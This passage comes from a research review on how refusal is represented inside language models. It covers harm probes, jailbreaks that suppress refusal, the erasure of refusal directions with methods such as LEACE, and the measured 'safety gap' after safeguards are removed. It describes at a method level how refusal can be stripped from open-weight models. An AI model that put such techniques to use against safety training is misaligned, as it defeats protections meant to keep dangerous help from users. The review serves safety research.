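The connection between the harm signal and refusal can fail. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, suppressed the refusal signal while the harm signal stayed strong. Training models to accept harmful requests also left the harm signal largely unchanged. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) found that in some languages with less training data, probes could still detect harm when the models failed to refuse.

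Some jailbreaks suppress the model's judgement that a request is harmful. Chua and colleagues studied three kinds of jailbreak. One suppressed the refusal signal and left the harm signal intact, and another suppressed both. With the third, the harm signal disappeared and the refusal signal was active, but the model complied anyway. That case fits poorly with the thin-switch view, because an active refusal direction was not enough to produce a refusal. In all three cases, signs of harm appeared once the model was writing its answer, although they were weaker for the jailbreak that suppressed both signals.

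If the judgement survives, a developer can monitor it directly. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harm signal in Qwen2. On prompts that used persuasion, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) suggests that such detectors need little data, because it found a stable harm direction with 100 labelled examples of each class. But as with any filter outside the model, someone who has the weights can run the model without the detector.

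A surviving judgement that a request is dangerous is also weak evidence of competence, because a model can recognise the danger without being able to carry out the request well. "Judgement" may also be too strong a word, since a probe could be detecting a dangerous topic rather than the model's assessment of it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* addresses this by comparing refusal with moral judgement. In OLMo-3, removing the refusal direction lowered the refusal rate from 0.25 to zero but lowered the model's score on moral judgements only slightly, from 0.75 to 0.73.

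*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* also tested which information a model uses when deciding whether to refuse. The test, run on one model, OLMo-3, took 42 pairs of matched requests and swapped parts of their activations that carry moral content. Swapping a larger part had more influence on moral judgements, but the influence on refusal stopped growing once it matched that of a single harm direction. A similar check on Llama suggested that its refusals draw on broader moral content. In OLMo-3, at least, moral understanding is much richer than the part of it that affects refusal.

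### Many parts and many points of control

Proponents of both views accept that removing one well-chosen direction stops most refusals of harmful requests in many of the models tested, with little damage to general ability. They can also accept that the model still recognises harm afterwards. They disagree about what underlies the direction, and much of that disagreement comes from counting different things.

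One can count the components that contribute to a behaviour, or its points of control, where a change can decide whether the behaviour happens at all. Joad and colleagues count components when they list features, and so does *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), which finds that refusals of harmless requests vary along more dimensions than refusals of harmful ones. But a behaviour with many components can have a single point of control. If the different kinds of refusal all depend on a shared core, disabling that core stops all of them, however many features shape the wording.

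Refusal is not necessarily harder to remove when several components control it. Suppose three components each add 1 to a refusal score. If the model refuses only when the score is above 2.5, disabling any one of them stops the refusal, so each component is another weak point. If the model refuses whenever the score is above 0.5, the components are redundant, and stopping the refusal requires disabling all three.

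Concept cones resemble the fragile case more than the redundant one, because removing a single direction from a cone is often enough to stop a refusal. The independent directions in Gemma 2 2B show some redundancy, since removing several had more effect than removing one. Tamper resistance depends on the smallest number of components that someone has to disable together to stop refusals, and that number can be one even when the refusal mechanism is very intricate.

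## Whether ease of erasure shows that refusal is shallow

A single linear edit can remove refusal, and many people infer from this that refusal must be shallow. One way to test the inference is to make the same kind of edit to something nobody would call shallow, such as a model's knowledge of grammar. Researchers erased grammatical information from language models several years before anyone tried to erase refusal, and their experiments show which controls we need before drawing the inference.

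### What a probe can read and what a model uses

A linear probe can classify its training examples perfectly even if the model doesn't represent the concept being probed. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) trained probes to separate 24 questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors from 24 matched controls. The probes were 100% accurate in all nine models. But in Qwen3-8B, probes for food versus technology and probes trained on randomly shuffled labels were also 100% accurate, because with only 48 examples in 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate any two groups. On held-out questions, accuracy fell to about 50% for the shuffled labels but stayed between 73% and 100% for the real ones, so the models do carry a general signal for political sensitivity.

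A model can have such a signal without refusing. Yi-1.5-9B had the signal but never refused a political question in English, though Frank excluded it from the main results because of data quality problems.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed testing whether a model uses a property by erasing it and checking whether the model gets worse at its task. They erased six grammatical properties from BERT's activations with INLP and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Because any edit can do damage, they also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. In another control, they gave the network the correct labels for the erased property and retrained the layers after the edit. If accuracy recovered, the missing property probably explained the loss.

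A linear probe was 85.1% accurate at recognising the start of a phrase, compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer. Yet erasing this information raised word prediction accuracy slightly, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Both word prediction figures are high because the word to be predicted was visible in the input. When the researchers hid it, accuracy fell by 0.8 points after the erasure and 0.3 after a random edit, so BERT may make a little use of phrase boundaries in its normal task. With the words visible, erasing coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on) lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4.5 for the random edit. Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy did not predict how much erasing a property would lower word prediction accuracy.

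For some properties, though, INLP removed so many dimensions that the random control was no longer informative. Erasing each word's syntactic role meant removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much harm.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments with better erasers. The table shows the percentage of words that BERT predicted correctly after each edit, compared with 94.1% before editing. Each "random" column shows the effect of removing as many random directions as the eraser to its left removed.

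| Property erased | INLP, 2020 | Random | INLP, 2025 rerun | Random | LEACE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic role | 7.1% | 12.3% | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine part of speech | 12.3% | 56.5% | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | 61.9% | 89.7% | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

In the rerun, INLP did less damage than random edits for two of the three properties, so it could not show that BERT used those two. LEACE needed at most 45 directions and did clearly more damage than its random control for every property. So did mean projection, which removes the differences between class means without LEACE's correction for correlations.

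LEACE, the better eraser, also changed the ranking of properties by importance. Syntactic role had looked most important with INLP, where erasing it caused a loss of 87 points. With LEACE, erasing it caused a loss of 7 points, while erasing fine part of speech caused a loss of 23. An imprecise eraser can therefore greatly exaggerate how much a model depends on a property.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, suggest checking the edit itself before interpreting its effect on behaviour. They use separately trained probes to measure its completeness *C* (how fully it changed the target property) and its selectivity *S* (how little it changed anything else), and combine the two as

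reliability = 2CS / (C + S)

An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective but has zero completeness, so its reliability score is zero. In tests on BERT, erasing information about whether a noun was singular or plural was far less reliable than switching it from one to the other. The tests used the erasers INLP and R-LACE, so the result may not extend to LEACE. It still suggests giving more weight to refusal experiments that switch a model between refusing and complying than to those that only delete a direction.

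### Part of speech is erasable too

The most useful comparison for refusal comes from *LEACE*, in which Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at every layer of seven language models. They measured the models' loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions. A lower loss means better predictions.

In LLaMA 7B, erasing part of speech raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing a random subspace of the same dimension at every layer left it at 0.69. The probability the model gave each correct byte fell from about 62% on average to about 30%. A predictor that ignores context and uses only token frequencies has a loss of 2.90. Context had therefore lowered LLaMA 7B's loss by 2.21 bits per byte, and the erasure reversed 1.04 of that, or nearly half.

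The size of the result again depended on the eraser. SAL (Spectral Attribute Removal), which does not adjust for correlations between features, raised LLaMA 7B's loss to 3.24. Even with LEACE, three of the four Pythia models ended up with a higher loss than the predictor that ignores context. These models lost more than part-of-speech information, so the LLaMA figures are the better guide to how much models use part of speech.

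Language models depend on part of speech for much of what they do, yet it can be linearly erased. Since LEACE can linearly erase any attribute, its success cannot distinguish shallow attributes from deep ones. Refusal stands out because removing it does little harm to a model's other abilities. When Arditi and colleagues erased the refusal direction, scores on most benchmarks hardly changed.

The comparison is not quite fair. Part of speech is relevant to nearly every word a model predicts, but refusal is relevant to only a small share of requests, so one would expect erasing refusal to do less harm, however deeply the model had learned it. The random control is also weaker than it looks, because it matches the number of directions removed but not the size of the change. A random 17-dimensional subspace of LLaMA 7B's 4,096-dimensional activations contains about 0.4% of the variance on average.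 The part-of-speech directions probably contain much more, so some of the damage from erasing them may come from the larger edit.

### What a small side effect supports

In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), random perturbations did not clearly change how often models declined to answer, though the researchers ran this control only once. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that removing random directions reduced refusal only in the smallest model tested. The effect on refusal therefore depends on which direction is changed and is not just a result of disturbing the model.

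If removing that direction also leaves other abilities intact, then refusal is separable from them. But something a model learned thoroughly in pretraining can also be separable. BERT, for example, learned about gender in pretraining, yet erasing that information hardly affected its prediction of professions. So a small side effect doesn't prove that a behaviour was learned late or that training barely changed the model.

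*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* suggests a more specific reason for the small side effects. In OLMo-3, the refusal direction was among the 10% of directions along which activations vary least. Removing it therefore either changes most activations only slightly or shifts them all by a similar amount. This fits the idea that training added a control in a little-used part of the activation space.

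A small side effect bears differently on each of the four meanings of "shallow":

- It supports few-dimensions shallowness, provided that the claim is about a point of control and not about the number of components involved.
- It also supports cheap-to-undo shallowness, because an edit that stopped refusals by wrecking the model would be useless to anyone who wanted the model's help. It does not measure what further training would cost, or how another model would respond.
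- For capability-untouched shallowness, the support is indirect, because the benchmarks did not test the tasks that the model used to refuse.
- It has no bearing on first-words shallowness, since an edit that applies throughout an answer cannot show where in the answer safety training had its effect.

The side effects of removing refusal are not always small. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), removing a refusal direction generally lowered the scores of four reasoning models on hard tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning. These tests may reveal damage that easier benchmarks miss, or refusal may be harder to separate from other abilities in models that reason before they answer.

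The choice of test matters in ordinary chat models too. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that removing refusal from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its accuracy on moral judgements from 0.75 to 0.604, while random edits left it at about 0.747. The same experiment on OLMo-3 had almost no effect. Anyone claiming that removing refusal has no side effects should also test related abilities such as moral judgement, where side effects are more likely than in arithmetic or school science.

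### Refusal measured from a reference point

In *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) also apply erasure theory directly to refusal. They question an assumption made in most work on directions, that a zero component along a concept's direction means the concept is absent, so an activation with no component along the refusal direction contains no refusal. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, like the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the constant determines where zero falls.

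They write an activation *v* as

v = v₀ + (a part at right angles to r) + αr

where *r* is the refusal direction and *v₀* is a reference point. The amount of refusal is then

α = r · (v − v₀) / ‖r‖²

The usual linear description measures the component along *r* from the origin. Suppose this component averages 5 for harmless requests and 9 for harmful ones. Then even a request for a recipe would contain a good deal of "refusal", and a component of zero would be far from anything the later layers normally receive. If we measure from the harmless average instead, the averages become 0 and 4, which matches the model's behaviour better.

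Marshall and colleagues used this description to control refusal in ten open-weight models, with another model judging whether each answer was a refusal. In Llama 3 8B, the value they chose for α largely determined whether the model refused, whatever the request. Adding a multiple of the direction had less predictable effects, because harmful requests started further along it than harmless ones. The benefit of a reference point was clearest in a recurrent network, a different design from the transformers in most studies of refusal. Ordinary removal of the direction made this network produce nonsense, but with a suitable reference point its text stayed coherent. In some models, no method fully controlled refusal.

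The result makes side effects harder to interpret. If removing refusal damages a model, refusal may be entangled with other abilities, or the edit may have moved the activations to values the model never normally produces. The second explanation fits the recurrent network better, because changing the reference point was enough to restore coherent text.

In preliminary experiments, Marshall and colleagues found that LEACE did not improve their control over refusal and in many cases made it worse. LEACE might seem well suited to this problem because it includes a constant term and makes the smallest edit that achieves linear guardedness. They report no figures, so it is unclear how large the effect was or whether it held in most of the models.

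They suggest that a linear method may be unable to erase refusal fully, but there are other possible reasons. LEACE moves the average activation of each class to the overall average. In the example above, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, that average is 7, halfway between the two class averages. A linear predictor can then no longer separate the classes, but the theorem doesn't imply that the model will comply. It might refuse some requests of each kind or behave erratically.

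*LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of model behaviour, uses LEACE only where one class means that the concept is absent, as when a patient lacks a symptom. It considers erasure ill-defined for a change between two real states, such as one occupation and another. LEACE's mathematics treats all classes alike and does not need an absent class, but interpreting the result may require one. This difficulty is relevant to refusal because complying with a request is also a behaviour, so a model without refusal is not the same as a model with no tendency to refuse or comply.

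The cause could also be statistical. LEACE relies on an estimate of how thousands of dimensions vary together, which is hard to get from a modest number of prompts. A simpler edit that ignores these correlations may be more stable in practice, even if it is less precise in theory. The preliminary results don't help distinguish between these explanations.

### Alignment as the erasure of harmful concepts

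In *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extend the analogy with erasure by describing safety alignment as the task of erasing harmful concepts from a model's activations while preserving all harmless information. They argue that this is impossible in general if harm is represented nonlinearly. Their theorem states that, among edits that make the activations independent of the concept, replacing every activation with the overall average causes the least distortion. If so, any perfect eraser that kept something useful would distort the activations more than an eraser that kept nothing.

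The theorem is false as stated. The earlier example of four points, where the class depends on whether the two coordinates have the same sign, is a counterexample. Setting the first coordinate to zero hides the class completely but keeps the useful information in the second. The mean squared change is 1, compared with 2 for replacing every point with the average, (0, 0). Nonlinear erasure can do a lot of damage in practice, but this theorem does not show that it must destroy all the information.

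Yang and colleagues' method, COCA (Concept Concentration), does not depend on the theorem. They rewrite the training examples so that the model reasons about a request and names any harmful concepts in it before refusing or answering. This lowered the average success rate of six kinds of jailbreak from 44.9% to 10.4% for one way of training Llama-3.1-8B, and from 44.3% to 22.4% for another. Average scores on mathematics and coding stayed about the same. When the researchers replaced the specific concepts in the examples with one generic phrase, every kind of jailbreak succeeded more often, so naming the particular harm seems to help.

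This is an odd kind of erasure, because the model learns to state the harmful concept in words. Training also made its activations for harmful and helpful requests easier to tell apart, which is the opposite of erasure by the standard of linear guardedness. Yang and colleagues value the clearer separation partly because it should make later linear edits more effective. But if the model represents harm mostly along one direction, someone with the weights may also be able to interfere with that representation more easily. COCA could thus make a model harder to jailbreak with prompts without making it more resistant to tampering.

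They also tested affine concept editing as a safety method. It kept the average jailbreak success rate at 9.3%, but the average score on mathematics and coding was only 7.3%, compared with about 44% for the other methods. The edit may have badly damaged the model, or it may have made the model refuse the mathematics and coding problems, since the method is designed to hold refusal at a set level regardless of the request. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

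### Erasing the subject of a request

LEACE has had a larger effect when researchers erased the subject that prompts a refusal instead of the refusal itself. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, fitted LEACE on 150 politically sensitive prompts and 150 prompts about other taboo subjects, then tested two models on 3,600 political prompts. The refusal rate of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 63.1% to 14.9%, and that of OLMo 7B from 21.0% to 9.4%. This suggests that refusal of such prompts, particularly in Llama, depends on a linear signal about politics.

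The drop in refusals is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Yadav and colleagues report no comparison with a random edit. Their refusal rate also leaves out irrelevant and nonsensical answers, so a damaged model could appear to have stopped refusing. Such damage is plausible because the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 stopped working altogether after the same kind of erasure.

The check on whether the erasure worked raises doubts too. On Llama's edited activations, a probe for political content was right 35% of the time, which the researchers take as a sign of success because it is below chance. But if the two classes are equally common, perfect erasure should give about 50%, and reversing this probe's answers would make it right 65% of the time.

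Frank found that removing the political direction from Qwen3-8B stopped refusals, but 39% of the answers then described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and another 20% gave the wrong date. Removing the model's safety direction produced no answers about the wrong event. The political direction seems to have carried part of the model's information about the question's subject. The edits were strong enough to reverse the political component instead of just deleting it, which may have made the errors worse.

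Frank reports that three other models gave accurate answers after the political direction was removed. In human ratings of 32 answers, the number rated accurate rose modestly, from 15 to 17, and the number that evaded the question fell from 6 to 4. These models made no such errors about events, but they had shown little evasion to begin with.

### Where the analogy with erasure breaks

Erasure is meant to remove information, while refusal training is meant to change a response. These aims conflict when the information is whether a request is harmful, because a model needs it to refuse selectively. If the model's activations carried no information about harm, it would be equally likely to refuse harmful and harmless requests. So a harm signal that survives safety training doesn't show that erasure failed, and COCA's results suggest that making the signal clearer can improve refusal.

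The analogy works better for the harmful capability, which may survive refusal training even if ordinary requests no longer elicit it. It is still loose, because a theorem establishes which predictors will fail after LEACE, while nobody has defined a class of requests that is certain to fail after refusal training.

What a model uses now is also different from what it could learn to use. Canby and colleagues point out that earlier criticism of erasure methods was often based on testing whether a network could recover an erased property after more training. Amnesic probing tests what the network uses now. Removing a refusal direction likewise shows what the model's present refusals depend on. It does not show whether a missing capability has been suppressed or removed, because that depends on how much training would restore it.

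A better experiment would start with models whose knowledge is known in advance. Researchers could invent a harmless subject, such as the rules of a fictional game, and pretrain three small models with the same recipe:

1. One model learns the game and gets no refusal training on it.
2. Another learns the game and then learns to refuse questions about it.
3. The last never sees the game but learns to refuse questions about it.

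The researchers would then apply the same kind of edit to all three models and measure compliance and competence separately. Editing the first model would show any damage from the edit itself. Suppose this model then answers 78% of questions correctly, and guessing gives 25%. If the second model also reaches about 78% once it stops refusing, its refusal training only suppressed the knowledge. A score of 40% would suggest that the training had removed much of the knowledge, or at least made it unrecoverable with this edit, and further training could help determine which. The third model should comply and still score about 25%. If it scored much higher, the answers could be inferred from the test questions themselves.

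This experiment needs a random edit matched for both the size of the change and the number of directions. It would also help to remove an equally uncommon behaviour that the models learned in pretraining, such as writing in verse. If that removal had equally small side effects, the small side effects of removing refusal would be weak evidence about safety training in particular.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* leaves open whether refusal would be harder to remove if it drew on more of a model's moral understanding. Comparing the study's four models cannot settle this, because they differ in their makers, training data and design. Researchers would have to start from one base model, train some copies to refuse on a narrow cue for harm and others to refuse on broader moral grounds, then compare how large an edit it takes to stop each copy from refusing and how much else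 the edit removes.

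## What safety fine-tuning changes inside a model

Researchers can test whether capabilities survive safety fine-tuning by comparing a base model with the chat models built from it. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares several open-weight base models, chiefly Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with versions that had only supervised fine-tuning and with the finished chat models. Post-training, meaning everything after pretraining, covers much more than safety, so a difference between a base model and a chat model may not come from the safety data. But if all of post-training left something in place, the safety part probably did too.

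### Finding where a model keeps a fact

Du and colleagues used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. They gave the model pairs of statements, such as one placing Paris in France and one placing Seattle in France, and asked whether each was true. Each test took three runs:

1. The model processes the true statement, and the researchers save its activation at every layer and token.
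2. The model processes the false statement, and they save those activations too.
3. The model processes the false statement again, but with one activation replaced by its counterpart from the true statement.

They then computed how far the third run leaned towards "TRUE":

M = log( P("TRUE") / P("FALSE") )

If the model gives "TRUE" a probability of 0.1 and "FALSE" 0.9, M is about −2.2. If patching in the activation for "Paris" at some layer reverses those probabilities, M rises to about 2.2. That activation therefore contains information that determines the answer. Repeating the test for every layer and token shows where the fact affects the answer.

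For Llama-3.1-8B, the maps of the base and chat models had correlations between 0.981 and 0.998 on seven sets of statements. But the researchers set every value in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the maps. Most positions probably have little influence on the answer, so two maps can correlate highly largely because both are zero at many of the same positions. At single positions, the maps differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two models store these facts in the same general places, but the correlations overstate how closely the maps match.

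Two models could also store a fact in the same place but encode it differently. To test this, Du and colleagues patched activations between the base model and the chat model. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the chat model, but activations from the chat model often failed in the base model. The chat model can evidently still use the old encoding of a fact, but it has also developed new encodings that the base model cannot use. So the knowledge is preserved, but its encoding changes somewhat, even for facts as simple as which country a city is in.

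The models' representation of truth changed less. The researchers computed a truthfulness direction, the difference between a model's mean activations on true and on false statements, and used it as a linear probe. The base model's probes classified the chat model's activations about as accurately as the chat model's own probes did, with accuracy differing by less than four percentage points on all six test sets. Shifting the chat model's activations along the base model's direction also changed its answers about as effectively as shifting them along its own.

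### A different direction for refusal

The refusal direction did change. Du and colleagues took a direction from each of the three versions of Llama-3.1-8B and tested these directions on the finished chat model, counting the replies that opened with typical refusal words.

| Source of the direction | Refusals of harmful requests after removing it | Refusals of harmless requests after adding it |
|---|---|---|
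| No edit | 98% | 0% |
| Finished chat model | 1% | 100% |
| Supervised version | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on the finished chat model. In the supervised version, adding it raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 85%, but removing it changed nothing.

The base and chat models' directions could differ greatly even if training had kept the base model's whole refusal mechanism and only connected it more firmly to harm. The base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests, so its direction must reflect mostly what the requests are about, and only slightly whether the model will refuse. The chat model's direction also reflects a strong difference in refusal. A difference between the directions therefore doesn't show that training replaced one refusal mechanism with another.

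In *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (2024), Kissane and colleagues took refusal directions from chat models and added them to the activations of the corresponding base models, which then refused far more often. So the later layers of those base models could already turn such an activation into a refusal. Without any edit, the three base models in the main experiment refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions.

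One possible explanation is that recent pretraining data contain refusals written by earlier chatbots. To check this, the researchers included LLaMA 1 7B, whose pretraining data predate ChatGPT. It also refused about half of the harmful requests, but removing a refusal direction hardly changed how often it refused. Pythia 12B, an older model they tried later, refused 13%, but it often produced nonsense. When the requests followed a description of a helpful assistant, it refused all of them, often replying that it could not understand or do the task. Some "refusals" by weak base models are therefore closer to confused output than to safety behavior. Refusal rates also depend heavily on the wording around the request, which may be why *How I Aligned Your Model* found that base models almost never refuse.

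The effect of training on refusal also depends on the method. Nguyen and colleagues found that three training methods each produced a refusal direction different from the base model's and from the other two. In all three model families, the directions were closest to each other for the two methods that didn't include reasoning about safety. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal signal peaked in the middle to later layers after training with those two methods, but rose gradually through the network after training with reasoning.

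### How a small change to the weights can divert a behaviour

Two studies from 2024 examined the changes in models' weights. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used direct preference optimization to train GPT2-medium, a small model from 2019, to write less toxic text. Its average toxicity score on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text fell from 0.453 to 0.208, and its general ability to predict text became only slightly worse.

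They concentrated on the feedforward part of each layer, which adds up a large number of fixed vectors:

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + … , where mᵢ = σ(x · kᵢ)

Here *x* is the incoming activation, *kᵢ* is the key that determines when component *i* becomes active, *vᵢ* is what that component adds to the output, and σ is a function that lets positive values through and nearly blocks negative ones. Some of the vectors *vᵢ* made insults and obscenities more likely. Training changed the incoming activations but left these vectors and their keys almost unaltered. Suppose one of these components has the key (1, 0) and a prompt produced the activation (2, 1) before training. The dot product is 2, so the component is active. If training shifts the activation to (0.2, 1), the dot product falls to 0.2 and the component contributes very little, even though its key and output vector are the same.

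Many tiny changes in earlier layers produced this shift. The weights before and after training had cosine similarities above 0.99, but that is weak evidence that the model kept its toxic ability, because small changes in many weights can add up to a large change in behaviour. Better evidence is that a small edit, without any retraining, brought the toxicity score back to 0.458, slightly above its level before training. Lee and colleagues conclude that training bypassed the ability rather than removing it. They suspect the changes were small and widespread because preference training penalises a model for moving far from its starting point.

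Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, built an artificial language to control exactly what was unsafe. Each input combined a task with some material to perform it on, and only certain combinations were unsafe, just as an instruction to "design" something can be harmless or harmful depending on what is being designed. They trained a small model on this language, then taught it to give an empty response to unsafe inputs.

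Let *W* be a weight matrix before the safety training and Δ*W* the change that the training makes. For an input *a* to that matrix, the new output is

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + ΔWa

Jain and colleagues found that Δ*Wa* was close to zero for safe inputs and larger for unsafe ones. The change also pointed mostly in directions that *W* itself could not produce. As a two-dimensional example, let the first number in an input represent its content and the second how unsafe it looks. Suppose *W* turns (c, u) into (c, 0), and Δ*W* turns it into (0, 3u). A safe input (1, 0) gives (1, 0) both before and after training. An unsafe input (1, 1) gives (1, 0) before and (1, 3) after. The output keeps the content but gains a strong signal that later layers can turn into a refusal.

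If a jailbreak makes the unsafe input look like (1, 0.1), the output is (1, 0.3), nearly the same as for a safe input. In the experiments, too, successful jailbreaks had activations close to those of safe inputs, and Δ*W* hardly affected them. One type of jailbreak succeeded 97.2% of the time against the preference-trained model, which suggests that the model could still do most of the tasks it had learned to decline.

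Jain and colleagues found similar clusters of safe and unsafe inputs in Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. They compared the base version of each model with its chat version, so the difference includes everything else the chat models learned. The artificial language gives cleaner evidence about safety training, but its tasks only replace one symbol with another. This makes it harder to infer whether a capability with many interacting parts survives equally well.

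### Answers that a model has but does not give

Larger and newer models show some of the same separation between what a model encodes and what it will output. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) asked 26 models, including OLMo-3 32B and GPT-5, survey questions about social values and compared the answers with those of people in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. When a model refused, they took the probabilities it gave the permitted answers at the first token of its reply, rescaled them to add up to one, and took the average.

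Suppose the answers run from 1 to 4, and a model assigns a probability of 0.96 to a word that begins a refusal, 0.01 to "3" and 0.03 to "4". Rescaling the two answer probabilities to sum to 1 gives 0.25 and 0.75, for an average answer of 3.75. If the survey average is 3.45, the error is 0.3, a tenth of the scale's range of 3, and the model scores 0.9.

On the 29 most sensitive questions, withheld answers scored 0.718 on average, and answers that models gave freely scored 0.690. Withheld answers scored better in 19 of the 23 models that had been through the later stages of training. The gap is small, and some of it may come from the method, because an average over several options tends to fall nearer a survey average than one chosen option does. That bias should also appear on less sensitive questions, but Zahraei and colleagues found no such gap on moderately sensitive ones. A harder problem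 is that the two scores come from different questions, since the models refused some and answered others. The result shows that refusing models often had a reasonable answer available, but not that they contained more knowledge about the subjects they refused to discuss.

The researchers also followed OLMo-3 32B through three stages of training. Its refusal rate on the sensitive questions rose from 9.3% to 18.6% and then 35.7%, while its accuracy went from 0.599 to 0.670 and then 0.667. They take this as a sign that training made the model withhold more answers without damaging its underlying knowledge. But the accuracy figures cover only the questions the model answered, so accuracy could have stayed level because the model began refusing questions it would have got wrong. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy on sensitive questions and almost no excess refusal, so a capable model need not withhold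 such answers.

### The safety gap

For risk, it matters more how much *hazardous* ability a user could bring out of a model. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimate this with two tests. One is WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, on which they measure accuracy. The other is a set of open-ended dangerous requests, on which an automated judge measures how often the model complies. Their estimate of "effective dangerous capability" is

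accuracy × compliance

and the safety gap is the increase in this product when someone removes the model's safeguards.

In biology, the released Llama-3.1-405B answered 85% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and complied with 3% of the dangerous requests, so accuracy times compliance was 0.85 × 0.03, or about 0.03. After further training had removed most of its refusals, accuracy was still 85% but compliance was 80%, giving 0.68. The gap of about 0.65 comes entirely from compliance.

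The same calculation for five Llama models gives the following figures.

| Model size | Accuracy before → after | Compliance before → after | Product before → after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% → 57% | 2% → 58% | 0.01 → 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 66% → 67% | 3% → 70% | 0.02 → 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 73% → 73% | 0% → 73% | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion | 82% → 82% | 18% → 78% | 0.15 → 0.64 | 0.49 |
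| 405 billion | 85% → 85% | 3% → 80% | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.65 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models grow. In Llama, the product of accuracy and compliance after removal rises at every step, but the gap dips at 70 billion parameters because that model already complied more often as released. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the gap went from slightly negative in the smallest model, which had refused little to begin with, to about 0.6 in the two largest. Between the smallest and largest Llama models, accuracy after removal rose by a factor of about 1.5 and compliance by a factor of about 1.4, so the trend reflects both greater knowledge and a stronger response to the retraining.

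The almost constant accuracy is good evidence that refusal training had not kept this knowledge from showing up on a multiple-choice test. Multiplying compliance by accuracy gives a rougher measure. With four options per question, a model that always complies but guesses at random would score 0.25. The product also assumes that compliance and accuracy are unrelated. For example, a model might be able to answer half of all dangerous requests perfectly and the other half correctly only 50% of the time, for an average accuracy of 75%. If it complied with half of all requests, the product would be 0.375. But the true rate of accurate help would be 0.5 if it complied only with the requests it could answer perfectly, and 0.25 if it complied only with the others.

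Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the measure would overestimate the danger if models answer dangerous requests less well than the harmless questions in WMDP. A direct test would need realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, which they judged too risky to publish. FAR.AI, the organisation behind the work, adds in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap between Safety Trained and Helpful Only LLMs* that its small datasets may not fully reveal a model's helpfulness or dangerous capabilities.

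### Why multiple-choice tests can miss refusal

A model with a high WMDP score may still refuse to help with the same subject in conversation. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on the WMDP questions with and without the answer options. Without the options, Llama refused in about 10% of its responses and Qwen in about 1%. With the options, both models almost always chose a letter, even for questions that they refused most of the time in the open-ended form.

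The instruction to reply with a single letter was mainly what made Llama less likely to refuse, rather than the options themselves. On questions that Llama usually refused, the probability of a word that typically opens a refusal was still about 0.5 when it saw the options without the instruction. Adding the instruction cut that probability to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75.

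When the request was open-ended, signs of a refusal built up gradually from about layer 11 of Llama. When it was multiple-choice, the model settled on a letter between layers 15 and 18 and no refusal formed. Its activations were also only about a third as similar to the refusal direction. Disabling the attention heads that contributed most to the choice of letter raised the probability of refusal only from about 0.008 to 0.05, so those heads explain a small part of the effect in Llama. Disabling such heads in Qwen did not restore refusal.

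The multiple-choice format is useful for measuring knowledge because it prevents refusal. Llama was about as accurate on the questions it usually refused as on those it never refused, and since this was the released model with no edits, removing safeguards can't explain its knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues go further and pick the letter with the highest probability, even when the model's most likely response is a refusal. But preventing refusal is a serious flaw in a safety test, because a model can learn to refuse reliably without its score changing. Finding out what a model will do also requires an open-ended test.

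### From single answers to long tasks

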